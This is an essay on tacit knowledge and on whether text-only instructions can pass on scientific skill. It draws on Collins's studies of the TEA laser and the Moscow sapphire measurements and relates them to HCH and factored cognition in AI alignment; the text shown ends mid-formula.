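# Tacit knowledge and the limits of written instructions in passing on scientific skill

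## What tacit knowledge is, and why HCH depends on writing

Tacit knowledge is knowledge or ability that people pass on through contact but that nobody has put, or nobody can put, into words, formulas or diagrams. A reader can use its opposite, explicit knowledge, without meeting the writer. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in the 1950s. From the 1970s, sociologists of science used it to explain why competent laboratories often could not get another laboratory's apparatus to work from a published description until somebody visited.

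The puzzle bears on HCH, a proposal from AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend. HCH is an imaginary tree of workers who answer a hard question by splitting it up among themselves and who communicate only in text. If much of scientific skill cannot be passed on in text, such a tree may be worse at science than we would expect from the number of its workers.

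### Knowing more than one can tell

Polanyi began *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell", and his example was recognizing a face. Most people can pick a friend out of a crowd of thousands. When asked how, they mention the hair or the nose, in terms that would also fit many others in the crowd.

Thornton (2013) points out in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* that Polanyi's slogan leaves unclear why we cannot tell all we know. A person may be able to put any piece of their knowledge into words, but not all of it at once. Or some pieces may be impossible to put into words at all. The difference matters a lot to anyone who has to work from written instructions, because spending more time writing them can solve only the first problem.

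Harry Collins, the Cardiff sociologist whose case studies shaped the subject, got the term from a referee. As he recalls in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he had written a study comparing how physicists learned to build a new kind of laser to learning a language. The referee told him that his subject was tacit knowledge, so he changed the subtitle. Collins studies how an ability spreads through a group and has never shared Polanyi's interest in individual insight. His working definition suits that purpose. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), he counts as tacit any knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot set out, or have not set out, in formulae, diagrams or verbal instructions. The words "have not" make the definition broad enough to cover trade secrets as well as the ability to speak grammatical English.

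### Five things a visit can pass on

Collins classifies tacit knowledge by what one experimenter can learn from spending time in another's laboratory, and he finds at least five kinds. The same five occur in baking, for example when nobody else can reproduce a baker's rye bread from her printed recipe.

She may be withholding something, such as the name of the mill that grinds her flour. Collins calls this concealed knowledge, and he includes in it the details that a journal has no room to print. He thinks it has little philosophical interest because the only obstacle is secrecy or logistics.

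With mismatched salience, knowledge goes unshared unintentionally. A new and difficult procedure has an indefinite number of variables that might matter, and the two parties attend to different ones. The baker doesn't think to mention that her dough rises in a cupboard out of the draught, and the learner, who is worrying about the flour, doesn't ask.

Ostensive knowledge is knowledge that words and photographs can't convey, so people pass it on by pointing, demonstrating or letting someone feel the thing itself. For example, a baker presses a learner's thumb into the dough and says "like that".

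People can also have knowledge without recognizing it. The baker always rinses her bowl in hot water just before she mixes, out of tidiness, and doesn't know that the warmth makes the loaf rise. A learner who works beside her will copy the habit without either of them noticing that it matters. Collins describes a similar case among the laser builders, who copied a short electrical lead from existing designs without necessarily knowing that its length mattered. Thornton objects that this is hardly knowledge, because nobody knew anything about the lead and the builders were lucky in what they copied. That is a fair point about the word "knowledge", but a reader of the instructions lacks the detail either way.

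The last kind is uncognized knowledge, an ability people exercise without knowing how. When the baker says "give it a bit longer if it looks sad", the learner understands her at once, though neither could state the rules they use to make sense of the sentence. Collins holds that people acquire such abilities only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. He also notes that every explicit instruction depends on them, since somebody has to be able to read it.

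Collins describes four ways in which difficult procedures eventually become routine. Personal contact reveals knowledge that was concealed or overlooked, or that could only be conveyed by pointing. Advances in the science reveal which unnoticed habits mattered, and people can then pass them on without meeting. An ability may also spread through a community while remaining tacit, or engineers may package the experiment in a "turnkey" device that anyone can switch on. Such a device need not contain a written version of the skill it replaces. According to Cardiff University's *Publications* page, Ribeiro and Collins made bread with and without a domestic bread machine for a 2007 study. They concluded that the machine mimicked only the mechanical side of a few of the baker's actions, and that the people around it supplied the rest.

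### Relational, somatic and collective

In his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) Collins started again, and this time sorted tacit knowledge by the reason why it is tacit.

Relational tacit knowledge is tacit only because somebody is keeping a secret or has not realised what the other person needs to hear. Collins says people can make it explicit easily enough, at least a bit at a time.

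Somatic tacit knowledge has to do with the human body and brain, and the standard example is balancing on a bicycle. Polanyi himself supplied the physics. A rider who is tipping over at an angle α has to steer into a curve on that side, and the radius *r* of the curve should vary with the speed *v* according to

*r* ∝ *v*² / α

The faster the bicycle or the smaller the tilt, the wider the curve. No one rides by this formula, but a robot with quicker reactions might, so Collins classifies riding as a skill that science can in principle write down.

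Collective tacit knowledge is part of the life of a society. Staying upright on a bicycle takes somatic knowledge, but riding through a city also requires knowing how to catch a driver's eye at a junction, which differs between Amsterdam and Delhi. Collins thinks nobody can make such knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that some future genius may prove him wrong. He grades the three kinds of tacit knowledge as weak, medium and strong, according to how much they resist being made explicit.

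The collective kind has attracted the most dispute. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, argues that a social account of how people understand and interpret one another explains everything Collins wants to explain, without a collective that holds the knowledge. On either view, people acquire the ability by dealing with others, which is what matters here. In 2007 Collins wrote that no known or foreseeable machine had access to this kind of knowledge. Language models can now form acceptable sentences, which was his favourite example of an ability that no one can spell out. This is evidence against his view of machines, but it leaves his view of writing largely unaffected, because the models do it without anyone having spelled it out.

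The two schemes do not match exactly, and Collins admits that he conflated the three kinds in his earlier writings. He classes secrets and mismatched saliences as relational. Commoncog's *The Three Kinds of Tacit Knowledge*, a practitioner's summary of the book, lists practitioners' ignorance of what matters in their own work among the reasons relational knowledge stays tacit, which would make unrecognized knowledge relational too. Ostensive knowledge is probably relational as well, since a minute's demonstration usually conveys it, but knowing how hard to press with a thumb is partly somatic. Uncognized knowledge can be somatic, like balance, or collective, like language, at least for those who think language is irreducibly social. Any real skill also mixes the kinds. Collins, analysing the work of a master baker, finds that a machine could do much of it, but that only a member of the society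 can judge which loaves are acceptable.

### Not written, costly to write, impossible to write

For a tree of workers who communicate in text, the distinction that matters is simpler than either of Collins's. It is between knowledge that a writer could pass on in text if they tried and knowledge that they couldn't.

Sometimes a sentence or two would have conveyed the knowledge, but nobody wrote it down. An author who kept it secret has to be willing to share it, while a reader can uncover an oversight by asking questions. Neither remedy helps with the baker's warm bowl, because she would answer every question honestly and still leave it out. Somebody has to vary the procedure to find out that the bowl's warmth matters.

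Other knowledge could be put into words, but only with more time or space than anyone will give it. Commoncog reports that researchers who study how experts make decisions in the field often take weeks or months to draw out what a practitioner knows. It also suggests that much relational knowledge will probably stay tacit forever because writing it down is too much trouble. A laboratory has little reason to write such knowledge down when colleagues can pick it up by talking.

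Knowledge is impossible to write when no text of any length would give the reader the ability. Collins treats the bicycle formula as making the skill of riding somewhat less tacit. Thornton replies that what a robot could do with a formula has no bearing on how a human cyclist knows how to ride. In *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge*, Soler and Zwart (2015) sensibly propose that anyone who calls knowledge tacit or explicable should add for whom, and when. So "impossible to write" means impossible to write for a particular reader at a particular time.

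| Collins's category of 2001 | Kind in his scheme of 2010 | What keeps it out of the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | Relational | Not written (secrecy), or costly (lack of space) |
| Mismatched salience | Relational | Not written: no one thinks to tell or to ask |
| Ostensive | Mostly relational, partly somatic | Costly, and sometimes impossible |
| Unrecognized | Relational | Not written: the writer does not know that it matters |
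| Uncognized | Somatic or collective | Impossible, for most readers at present |

People can often write something useful about a skill that nobody can write down. Pinch, Collins and Carbone watched a veterinary surgeon search for a ferret's uterus six times, fail to find it and close the wound. He could not have written rules for how the search should feel, but he could tell a novice to repeat it about half a dozen times before giving up.

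In the case studies, the kinds of tacit knowledge look alike from outside. Collins acknowledges that until someone makes relational knowledge explicit, it "looks and feels just like the other kinds", and the learner needs the company of a person who has it. So when a laboratory fails with the paper and succeeds after a visit, the episode shows that some knowledge was passed on during the visit, but not that a letter could never have conveyed it. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, thinks relational knowledge deserves more attention than Collins gives it, because that is where the line between tacit and explicit blurs. Lynch is right for the present purpose, if only because a tree of text might be able to recover relational knowledge.

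### A tree of workers who only write

Factored cognition is the idea of solving a hard problem by splitting it into small questions and giving each to a worker who sees little of the whole. The research organisation Ought worked on it in the late 2010s. In Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, each worker is a person who has fifteen minutes. One worker can solve only problems that take that long, but a chain of workers can solve longer ones if each leaves notes for the next. Workers can also give sub-questions to new workers, who can do the same, up to a limit on the total number of calls.

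Without the limit, the result is HCH, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described in 2016. It stands for "Humans consulting HCH", and its definition is also circular. A man named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. Each worker in this tree is called a node. Nobody can build HCH, but Christiano wanted to define precisely what a person would conclude with as much help and reflection as he could use, as a standard for judging what AI systems propose.

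In systems that someone could build, a trained model replaces the copies. Distillation trains a model to reproduce the answers of a slower system, so that the ability ends up in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A model might learn to give immediately the answer that a small tree of workers reached slowly, and then serve as the worker in a larger tree, though the messages inside each tree are still text.

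Ought's multiplication example shows how little each node sees. The top node receives the question "What is 351 × 5019?" It might split the problem into three parts and send each to a fresh worker. One of them opens a page that reads only "What is 300 × 5019?" She does not see the number 351, does not know that two other workers are multiplying 5019 by 50 and by 1, and does not know what her answer is for. She asks a sub-question, "What is 3 × 5019?", and a worker two levels below the top replies 15,057. The worker who asked adds two zeros and sends up 1,505,700. The top node also receives 250,950 and 5,019, adds the three numbers and returns 1,761,669. Because the top node never sees the multiplication by 3, a careless mistake there would have given it a wrong number that looked just like a right one.

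The top node may be more than one person. The clock has to stop while a worker waits for replies, or the tree gains nothing, but a worker who keeps thinking during the wait gets more than fifteen minutes. Ought prefers to have a different worker take over when the reply arrives. It concedes that this destroys any internal state the first worker had built up, but judges the loss "probably acceptable" as long as workers can leave notes. This assumes that workers will write down whatever is worth keeping from fifteen minutes of thought.

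The bet is safe for multiplication, because everything that matters about 3 × 5019 is in the question. When the tree gets the baker's question of why this loaf does not rise, the worker at the top node asks separately about the yeast, the flour and the temperature. The worker who gets the temperature question has textbook knowledge, but cannot touch the dough and has not been told about the bowl. If this worker begins to suspect the mixing stage near the end of the allotted fifteen minutes, but cannot defend the suspicion, they will probably leave it out of a short answer about temperature, and it will be lost when their time ends.

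HCH does soften the problem in one respect. Every node is a copy of Hugh, so every node starts with all that he knows, including his native language and whatever tacit skill his education gave him. Messages only have to carry what he did not know at the start and some node learned along the way. If Hugh is not a physicist, the tree has to get its physics from books and notes.

Computing power is not the obstacle either. Ought argues that a tree of this kind becomes computationally universal once its nodes can also pass along labels that stand for data they have not read. It could then carry out any computation that someone can break into explicit steps, but a researcher's judgement may not break into such steps.

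### What the success of institutions can prove

Much of the appeal of factored cognition comes from the example of large organisations. A car company or a field of science solves problems that no member could solve alone, and most members see only a small part of the work. If dividing labour makes this possible, a tree that divides it further might solve harder problems.

But the members of those organisations rely on more than memos. They train for years under people who already have the skill, move between groups, and watch one another work. As Commoncog tells it, Taiichi Ohno put off codifying Toyota's production system for years for fear of giving away its advantage, and when his book appeared in 1988, competitors mostly failed to adopt the system from it. Companies that hired Toyota's experts away could not reproduce it either, while new employees inside Toyota picked it up quickly.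 This is an anecdote without figures, and companies fail to copy their rivals for many reasons. Still, it suggests that a firm can divide its labour minutely and write its method down, yet depend on something the writing leaves out.

Institutions that divide labour also train people, exchange visits and share a practice, so whether their success supports a tree that has only text depends on why the missing knowledge was not written down. If most of what passes in a visit was simply left unwritten, the tree has some advantages over a scientific journal, because its nodes have no rivals to hide things from and a detail that one node lacks can be requested from another. If the knowledge would have taken a lot of work to write down, the answer depends on whether many workers with fifteen minutes each can do work that a laboratory with months to spare chose not to do. Where no text would have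 given the reader the ability, more nodes will not help, and the tree can do only what its one human could already do when he sat down.

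## Building the TEA laser from published descriptions

The TEA laser (short for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide laser") is the best-known case of scientists failing to build a device from a paper and succeeding after a visit. Jacques Beaulieu invented it in the late 1960s at a Canadian defence laboratory in Quebec. It was a small device by the standards of physics. Several would fit in one room, the equipment cost £500 to £2,000, and any laser laboratory already had much of it. Yet in the years after the Canadians announced it, Collins could not find anyone who had built one from written descriptions alone.

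### An even discharge at atmospheric pressure

In a carbon dioxide laser, an electric current passing through the gas gives many of the molecules extra energy, which they release together as a beam of infrared light. More gas in the same space can store more energy, so in the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to run their lasers at higher pressure.

A current does not spread evenly through dense gas. At very low pressure it fills the tube with a steady glow. Above a few thousandths of an atmosphere it usually collapses into an arc, a thin bright channel, and almost no current reaches the rest of the gas. When the Canadians announced their laser in 1970, nobody else had got one to work above about half an atmosphere.

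Beaulieu sent the current across the tube instead of along it, so it had to cross only a few centimetres of gas and a manageable voltage could drive it. He also delivered it in pulses too short for an arc to build up. In the first version, the "pin-bar" laser, a row of pins faced a metal bar, and each pin had its own resistor to keep any one pin from taking all the current. Later "double discharge" lasers used a weak first discharge to prepare the gas for the main one. Someone who had already built a pin-bar laser could build another in a few days. A double discharge laser might take several weeks, because some of its parts were hard to machine.

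The whole design depends on speed. The current comes from a capacitor, which stores electric charge, and the inductance of the circuit slows it down. Inductance is a circuit's opposition to changes in its current, and longer wires have more of it. If we ignore electrical resistance, a capacitor of capacitance *C* discharging through an inductance *L* reaches its peak current after a time

*t* = (π/2) √(*LC*)

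Quadrupling the inductance doubles the time an arc has to form. A wire that is too long can therefore stop the laser from working, even if it connects the right parts.

### Seven laboratories and a test of success

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the ability to build the laser had reached Britain. He started in the summer of 1971, eighteen months after the first news of the device and some months before anyone could buy one. By asking at each laboratory who else was building TEA lasers, he found two government laboratories and five university departments. Four of the seven wanted to improve the laser, and the other three mainly wanted to use its beam in other experiments. He interviewed people at all seven, usually with a tour of the apparatus and detailed technical discussion, and later did the same at five North American laboratories that had helped to bring the technique to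 Britain. He disguised the laboratories' names, calling the Canadian inventors "Origin" and the most advanced British laboratory, which did defence research, "Grimbledon".

Asking for names can miss a builder whom nobody knows, and a loner who had got the laser working from the journals would refute the main finding. So Collins also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, went through applications to the Science Research Council, and looked up who had cited the original papers. He found three laboratories through the questionnaire, four through the applications and one through the citations, all of which he already knew about.

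This offers only limited reassurance, because each check missed at least three of the seven. If the checks were independent, and a loner was as easy to find as the others, the chance that all three would miss him is 4/7 × 3/7 × 6/7, or about one in five.

The laser suited the study because anyone could see who had succeeded. Collins recalls in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, so he could compare people whose laser worked with people who had built something that only looked like one. The test was a little less reliable in practice, because a newcomer's laser that failed on a given day might still have been built correctly. One physicist told him that laboratories didn't normally demonstrate their big lasers, because these worked perhaps one day in five and nobody could predict which.

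### Visits, telephone calls and go-betweens

By 1974 nobody Collins had spoken to had built a TEA laser using only written sources, whether journal articles, preprints or internal reports, though several people had tried. They had plenty to read, since about thirteen papers citing the original article were appearing each quarter.

Every laboratory in the study except Origin had learned from one that already had a working laser. Collins mapped twelve of these transfers. In four, somebody moved to the other laboratory for a long period, on a visiting fellowship, a student placement or a spell of work. The rest relied on shorter visits and telephone calls.

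Physicists who telephoned another laboratory couldn't watch or touch anything there, so whatever they learned from the calls must have come in spoken words. Collins doesn't report anyone who built a working laser through calls alone. Still, part of what he counts as personal contact was asking and answering questions, which workers in a tree like HCH can also do.

Visits often failed as well. Physicists would see a working laser, go home, build their own, find that it didn't work, and telephone or travel again. One British group, which had entered the field too late to be included in the sample, built what looked to them like an exact copy of a successful laser. When it did not work and they could not explain why, they gave up.

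Collins returned to the laser in *Changing Order* (1985), where he described the transfer of skill as invisible and capricious. In a passage reproduced in the course notes *Collins*, he says that scientists didn't know whether they had acquired the ability until they tried to build a laser. Even a learner with a willing and successful teacher was unlikely to succeed without extended contact, and some never succeeded at all. If that is right, the only way to tell whether a set of instructions is complete is to try to build a laser from it.

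Collins found that no one succeeded in building the laser when their informant was a "middle man" who had not built one himself. As evidence, the 1974 paper reports that every laboratory that passed on the skill had a working laser, and that people twice described failing to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one. Collins concluded that the knowledge cannot be separated from the person who carries it.

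Two failures are weak evidence for such a general conclusion, particularly when attempts to learn from experienced builders failed too. Still, there is good reason to expect a go-between to struggle. He can repeat what he was told, but he can't answer a question he never thought to ask, or look at the learner's apparatus and see what is wrong with it. In a tree like HCH, every node that relies on answers from below is this kind of go-between, though it has the advantage of being able to send a follow-up question back down. Collins does not say whether the two unsuccessful go-betweens could have gone back to their own informants.

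Eleven of the twelve links between laboratories grew out of an earlier connection. Six pairs of laboratories had already exchanged information about other things, such as other types of laser, and five more had some direct or indirect acquaintance. One North American laboratory got its link because a member had been best man at the wedding of someone who worked in another department of the source laboratory. The twelfth link began with a letter and was fragile until student placements strengthened it. Laboratories with useful connections may also have had more money or more experience with lasers, and Collins says that the number of visits a laboratory needed depended partly on the expertise it already had. Some of the difference between laboratories that visited and those that only read may therefore have had nothing to do with the visits.

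### Banister rail, a transformer and a long lead

A description could seem complete and still mislead builders, as happened with the electrodes of one double discharge laser. These had to follow a curve called a Rogowski profile, which keeps the electric field from concentrating at the edges, where an arc might start. The source laboratory supplied equations for the curve and gave the impression that the machining had to be very accurate. One laboratory tried to make electrodes to that standard and could not overcome the difficulties. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had complete success with electrodes it had filed roughly to shape using templates, as did an American one that used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

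The laboratory that failed had the equations, which are about as explicit as knowledge gets, but it lacked a remark such as "roughly will do". It went to the machine shop because it thought the tolerances were tight, so it would probably have done better with less instruction. Asking the source laboratory might not have helped either, because anyone who had only ever made accurate electrodes could not have known that crude ones would work until somebody tried the banister rail.

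But by then somebody had tried it. Collins uses the episode twice, first to show that the source laboratories did not understand their own lasers, and later to show what British laboratories lost by not talking to each other. He reckons that the laboratory that failed could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000, the price of an expensive laser. On this second reading, a letter could have conveyed everything about the electrodes, if a rival had been willing to write it.

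A spokesman at Origin told Collins about a laser that another laboratory had built successfully. Its success depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people at the time thought quite insignificant, and the spokesman saw this only because of his previous experience. Even in a full and honest account of their laser, the builders would have had no reason to mention the inductance. They could have answered any question about the transformer, but a reader would have needed to suspect already that it mattered in order to ask.

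Collins's favourite example in later years has been the short lead between the capacitor and the top electrode, which builders copied from existing designs. As he told Physics Today, the capacitor was big and heavy, and someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally stand it on the bench. The lead was then too long, its inductance was too high, and the laser would not work. People who had visited a working laser built a complicated metal framework to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. A circuit diagram shows which parts connect but not how far apart they are, and for most circuits this does no harm.

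The inventors were not much better informed. They developed the double discharge laser while trying to improve the pin-bar design. They replaced the pins with rows of fins, which did not work very well. They guessed that the electric field was too uniform, so they added a row of trigger wires to disturb it. The discharge improved, but they then found that the wires worked differently from how they had intended. One developer told Collins that he had four theories of how the device worked, which contradicted each other. Nobody had a full explanation to publish in 1971, and without one it is hard to know which details to include in a description.

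### Rivals who answered only what they were asked

A simpler explanation for the failure of the published descriptions is that their writers did not want them to work. The Canadians had operated the laser in early 1968 and kept it secret for two years. They submitted an article in late 1969, but the journal's referee found it not particularly interesting and the journal rejected it. They held a news conference instead, and most British physicists first heard of the laser from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970. The first article in a formal journal, two pages long, came out that June.

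Collins is certain that the early articles were little more than claims to priority. A member of Origin told him that what you publish shows you have done the work but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Some of the physicists thought the early articles would have misled a builder more than they helped. Another physicist complained of a growing number of "pseudo publications", which look like full articles but withhold something.

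Scientists stayed secretive face to face, though they were more polite about it. No one reported being flatly refused a visit, and nearly everyone told Collins at first that their laboratory was open to all. But hosts sometimes showed only part of the apparatus. One physicist visited another laboratory without learning how its members had managed to damage mirrors, although they later let Collins, who was not a competitor, see the equipment. Other hosts answered every question but volunteered nothing. One of them said that he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Collins got people to admit to this tactic only by asking detailed technical questions.

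The tactic works because visitors don't know what to ask, so the host can safely keep the secret. If the workers had no reason to compete, hosts would have no reason to keep secrets, but visitors still wouldn't know what to ask.

The British laboratories behaved like competitors. Among the six other than Grimbledon, eight of the fifteen possible pairs had not heard of each other's work on the laser. Grimbledon could have given any of them the full list, but apparently they had not made a point of asking. During his interviews, Collins identified others working on the laser, and he later deliberately told one laboratory about useful progress at another. Neither led to any new contact. Small laboratories were afraid that larger ones would pick up their ideas and go ahead faster. Grimbledon was far enough ahead to help everyone, though it became less accessible as the enquiries turned into a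 burden. Openness burdened the inventors too. One of them said that demands for lectures and conference appearances had stopped his development programme for a year, and that he had travelled 86,000 miles.

Secrecy explains the failure of the early articles very well, and it explains much of what the British universities never learned from one another. It does not explain the failures that followed open visits. Collins found no sign of military or industrial secrecy about the laser's design in Britain, and the Canadians received visitors from all over the world. Physicists who examined a working laser closely, with hosts who were trying to help, still missed crucial elements because the hosts did not know which elements were crucial. The transformer is the best evidence that something besides secrecy was at work, but it is a single anecdote from one experienced man.

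### From "nobody did" to "nobody could"

Collins wrote in 1974 that he could not say categorically that no laboratory would ever build a TEA laser from published sources. He also admitted that the case was untypical and probably suited his thesis unusually well. The field was new, so the physicists had learned few of the relevant skills as students, and much of the skill was visible in the apparatus.

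Collins's concession about published sources was narrow. He made it because someone might reinvent the laser without reading anything, and this had nearly happened. Grimbledon and a French laboratory built double discharge lasers within six months of Origin. Collins still thought that people do not pass on skills through the written word, and called this his major point. His study did not prove that the laser was impossible to build from print, though he believed something close to that.

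Collins's own retellings have drifted in the same direction. He told Physics Today that nobody could make the laser work without having spent time in a laboratory that already had one, but his original finding was only that he knew of nobody who had. He also said that the journals contained "very good information" about how to build it, although in 1974 he had written that the publications seemed to have no significant information content. The change matters because failed attempts to build the laser are evidence about the limits of writing if the published descriptions were good, but mostly about the people who wrote them if they were two-page priority claims.

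In *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (Fetz and Collins 2018), an interview about his career, Collins calls his finding "a very clean result". He says that people with a working laser had spent time with others who had one, and people whose lasers did not work had not. This leaves out everyone who visited a working laser, went home and failed, although both the paper and the book describe such people.

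In letters published in *Science as Craftwork with Integrity* (Mills and Collins, 2021), Collins likens reading descriptions of the laser to learning a spoken language from dictionaries and grammar primers, and says the reader would never become a "fluent" builder. The comparison helps explain why visits had to be long and why nobody could say exactly what they had learned. It fits some builders less well, because they needed only one more sentence of instruction, while a better dictionary would not make anyone fluent. For example, "Keep this lead short" would have been enough for a builder who had put the capacitor on the bench.

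Every omission that Collins describes, including those about the electrode tolerance, the transformer and the lead, would fit in a sentence once somebody knew it and was willing to tell. These examples don't show that a patient correspondent could have extracted all the missing knowledge, because Collins could only print what someone had managed to put into words. Anything the physicists picked up but could not describe would be missing from his list. The interviews hint at such knowledge. One developer said that the crucial part was the mechanical arrangement and how you get everything "integrated together", and compared it to the black art of building radar transmitters. That might be a skill no one could write down, or it might consist of many more details that would each fit in a sentence.

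Collins's study shows that the skill spread through contact with people who had built the laser, but not whether print could have been enough. Collins reports "several" failures from print without saying how many there were or how long people persisted. Everyone who succeeded had been in contact with a builder, but a stuck physicist who can telephone a builder will usually do so, even if another six months with the journals would have solved the problem. To test whether print was enough, someone would have had to give competent physicists a good description and prevent them from contacting builders.

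### What later builders could read

One attempt came close to such a trial. By the time Collins published, an article in the *Review of Scientific Instruments* had described a double discharge laser in exceptional detail, with scale drawings, coordinates, photographs, instructions for making a special machining tool, and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory decided to build the laser from this article. Its members first telephoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct. After the call, they decided to use graphite instead of aluminium for the electrodes and to pay someone else to machine them.

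Collins wrote only that the outcome should be interesting. In a later passage that Commoncog quotes, he includes papers with machining instructions and part numbers among those that were not enough by themselves. But the one attempt he had described in 1974 could not have tested this, because the builders had phoned the authors before they cut any metal. It does show that physicists with an excellent description did not trust it on the point where another laboratory had failed, and that one conversation led them to change both the material and the plan.

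Origin and another North American laboratory had sold patent rights to two Canadian firms, and also gave them engineers' drawings and continuing consultancy. Paying customers could therefore get fuller written instructions than the journals offered, but even they had someone to talk to. One British laboratory gave up on building a laser and bought a finished one.

Builders continued to write about how to make the laser. In *A high stability TEA CO2 laser system*, Maggs (1976) tried to bring together everything known about TEA laser design as of 1974 to deal with the practical difficulties of using such lasers. He did the work at the University of Essex, where Collins had first come across physicists struggling with the laser. Building the system was the main task of his two-year research fellowship, which followed a three-year studentship.

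Hobbyists now build a similar laser at home, using nitrogen or ordinary air instead of carbon dioxide. Hackaday's *How About a Nice Cuppa TEA Laser* (2020) calls TEA lasers "dead easy to make". The comparison with 1971 is loose, because the gas is different and the simplest versions need no mirrors. Hobbyists also have help that the physicists lacked, because the designs Hackaday recommends come in a long video in which the builder shows his lasers.

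The point about inductance, at least, which the visitors of 1971 took home in the form of a metal framework, is now available in writing. Tesla Down Under's *Nitrogen Laser 1*, an amateur's account of a first attempt that did not work, explains that the discharge lasts only about a billionth of a second, which makes the laser extremely sensitive to any inductance in the path of the current.

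## Repeating the Moscow sapphire measurements in Glasgow

The early articles on the TEA laser did little more than claim priority, but physicists who wanted to repeat the sapphire measurements of a group at Moscow State University had a detailed book on such measurements. The group's leader, Vladimir Braginsky, wrote it with two colleagues, and it appeared in English in 1985 as *Systems with Small Dissipation*. It included details as small as the use of pork fat. Yet nobody in the West matched the Moscow results for about twenty years, until a laboratory in Glasgow did so in June 1999, during a Russian physicist's second week of work there. Collins, who was doing fieldwork among gravitational-wave physicists at the time, interviewed the Glasgow group and watched some of its experiments.

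### How long a crystal rings

The Moscow group measured the quality factor, or *Q*, of sapphire, which indicates how slowly a vibration in the crystal dies away. A bell that rings for a long time has a high *Q*. Bourhill, Ivanov and Tobar (2015), in *Precision Measurement of a low-loss Cylindrical Dumbbell-Shaped Sapphire Mechanical Oscillator*, use the standard formula. If the crystal vibrates at a frequency *f*, and the amplitude falls to 1/e of its starting value (about 37 per cent) in a time *τ*, then

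*Q* = π*fτ*

The small crystals vibrated at about 40,000 cycles a second. Moscow's best *Q* at room temperature was 4 × 10⁸, which gives a *τ* of about 53 minutes. Before the summer of 1999, nobody elsewhere had measured a *Q* above about 5 × 10⁷, which gives a *τ* of about 7 minutes. Experimenters can work out *τ* from the first part of the decay, without waiting for the full *τ*. After 20 minutes, a crystal with Moscow's best *Q* would have lost nearly a third of its amplitude, which is enough for a good measurement.

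Gravitational waves change the distance between hanging mirrors by a tiny amount, and detectors look for that change with laser light. Heat also makes the mirrors vibrate, which can hide the signal. Mitrofanov, Chao and colleagues (2015) explain in *Technology for the next gravitational wave detectors* that the size of this thermal noise depends on how much vibrational energy the mirror material loses. This loss is 1/*Q*, and according to a grant record in KAKEN, the Japanese database of research grants, the amplitude of the thermal motion is proportional to the square root of the loss. Eight times the *Q* would therefore reduce thermal motion by a factor of about 2.8, and the Moscow figures made sapphire look like the best material known.

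Sapphire later turned out to have another source of noise at room temperature, because it expands too much when it warms. Room-temperature detectors don't use sapphire mirrors, although the cooled Japanese detector KAGRA does. This has no bearing on why the measurement was so hard to repeat.

It was hard because nobody can measure the crystal alone. Something has to hold it up, and whatever holds it takes some of its energy. The losses add:

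1/*Q*(measured) = 1/*Q*(crystal) + 1/*Q*(suspension) + 1/*Q*(remaining air)

If a crystal with a *Q* of 4 × 10⁸ gives a reading of 5 × 10⁷, seven-eighths of the energy loss occurs outside the crystal. Nearly every mistake makes the reading too low.

### Two visits, twenty set-ups and the wrong crystal

To take a reading, the experimenters hung a sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread or wire around its middle and clamped the ends of the loop above it. They pumped out the air, set the crystal ringing with an oscillating electric field, switched the field off and used a laser to track the ringing as it died away.

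Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow had tried to reach the Moscow values. In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow to learn the technique. Soon afterwards a member of the Moscow group, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week working in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high *Q* measurement.

Checkhov left a piece of Russian sapphire behind. The Glasgow group spent three weeks testing it with 20 different suspensions, each at several air pressures, but never got above about 2 × 10⁷. When they emailed Checkhov about the problem, he looked in the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had told them.

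Checkhov came back in the summer of 1999 with another piece of sapphire. He and the Glasgow physicists spent 90 hours in the laboratory between one Sunday and the next, and in mid-June they measured a *Q* above 10⁸. A sample grown in America gave a similar value, so the Russians' results did not depend on special crystals. A member of the Glasgow group then repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present, but had been in Glasgow for both of Checkhov's visits.

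This is good evidence that the skill moved with people, but it is less clear how much of the earlier failure came from a lack of skill. Some of the 20 suspensions may have been good but held a mediocre crystal. In 1999 the group got a better crystal and another week of teaching at the same time, and Collins does not say what they would have measured with the better crystal alone. A correct label on the first piece might have saved them some of the three weeks.

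### What Checkhov did differently

The leader of the Glasgow group, whom Collins calls Donald, said that most of all they learned patience. They used to experiment for a morning, get the same *Q* several times and be tempted to conclude that this was the *Q* of the crystal. Checkhov would spend days changing one thing after another by tiny amounts before he believed such a result.

He also made each attempt quicker. The Glasgow group had pumped air out for two and a half hours before every measurement. Checkhov stopped after about half that time and accepted a pressure ten or a hundred times higher, because he could learn most of what he needed from a rough vacuum and save the best vacuum for the final run. The group could have learned this shortcut from one sentence, and it nearly doubled the number of attempts they could fit into a day.

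He hung the crystal on as short a thread as possible, while the Glasgow group had used lengths like those planned for full-sized detectors. The reason for a short thread is physical, and the theory behind it had been in print for years. Locke, Tobar and Ivanov, in *Properties of a monolithic sapphire parametric transducer*, take a formula for the losses from the Moscow book. Without a very small term, it makes the energy lost through a wire of length *l* vary as

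loss ∝ *l* / [1 − cos(4π*fl*/*v*)]

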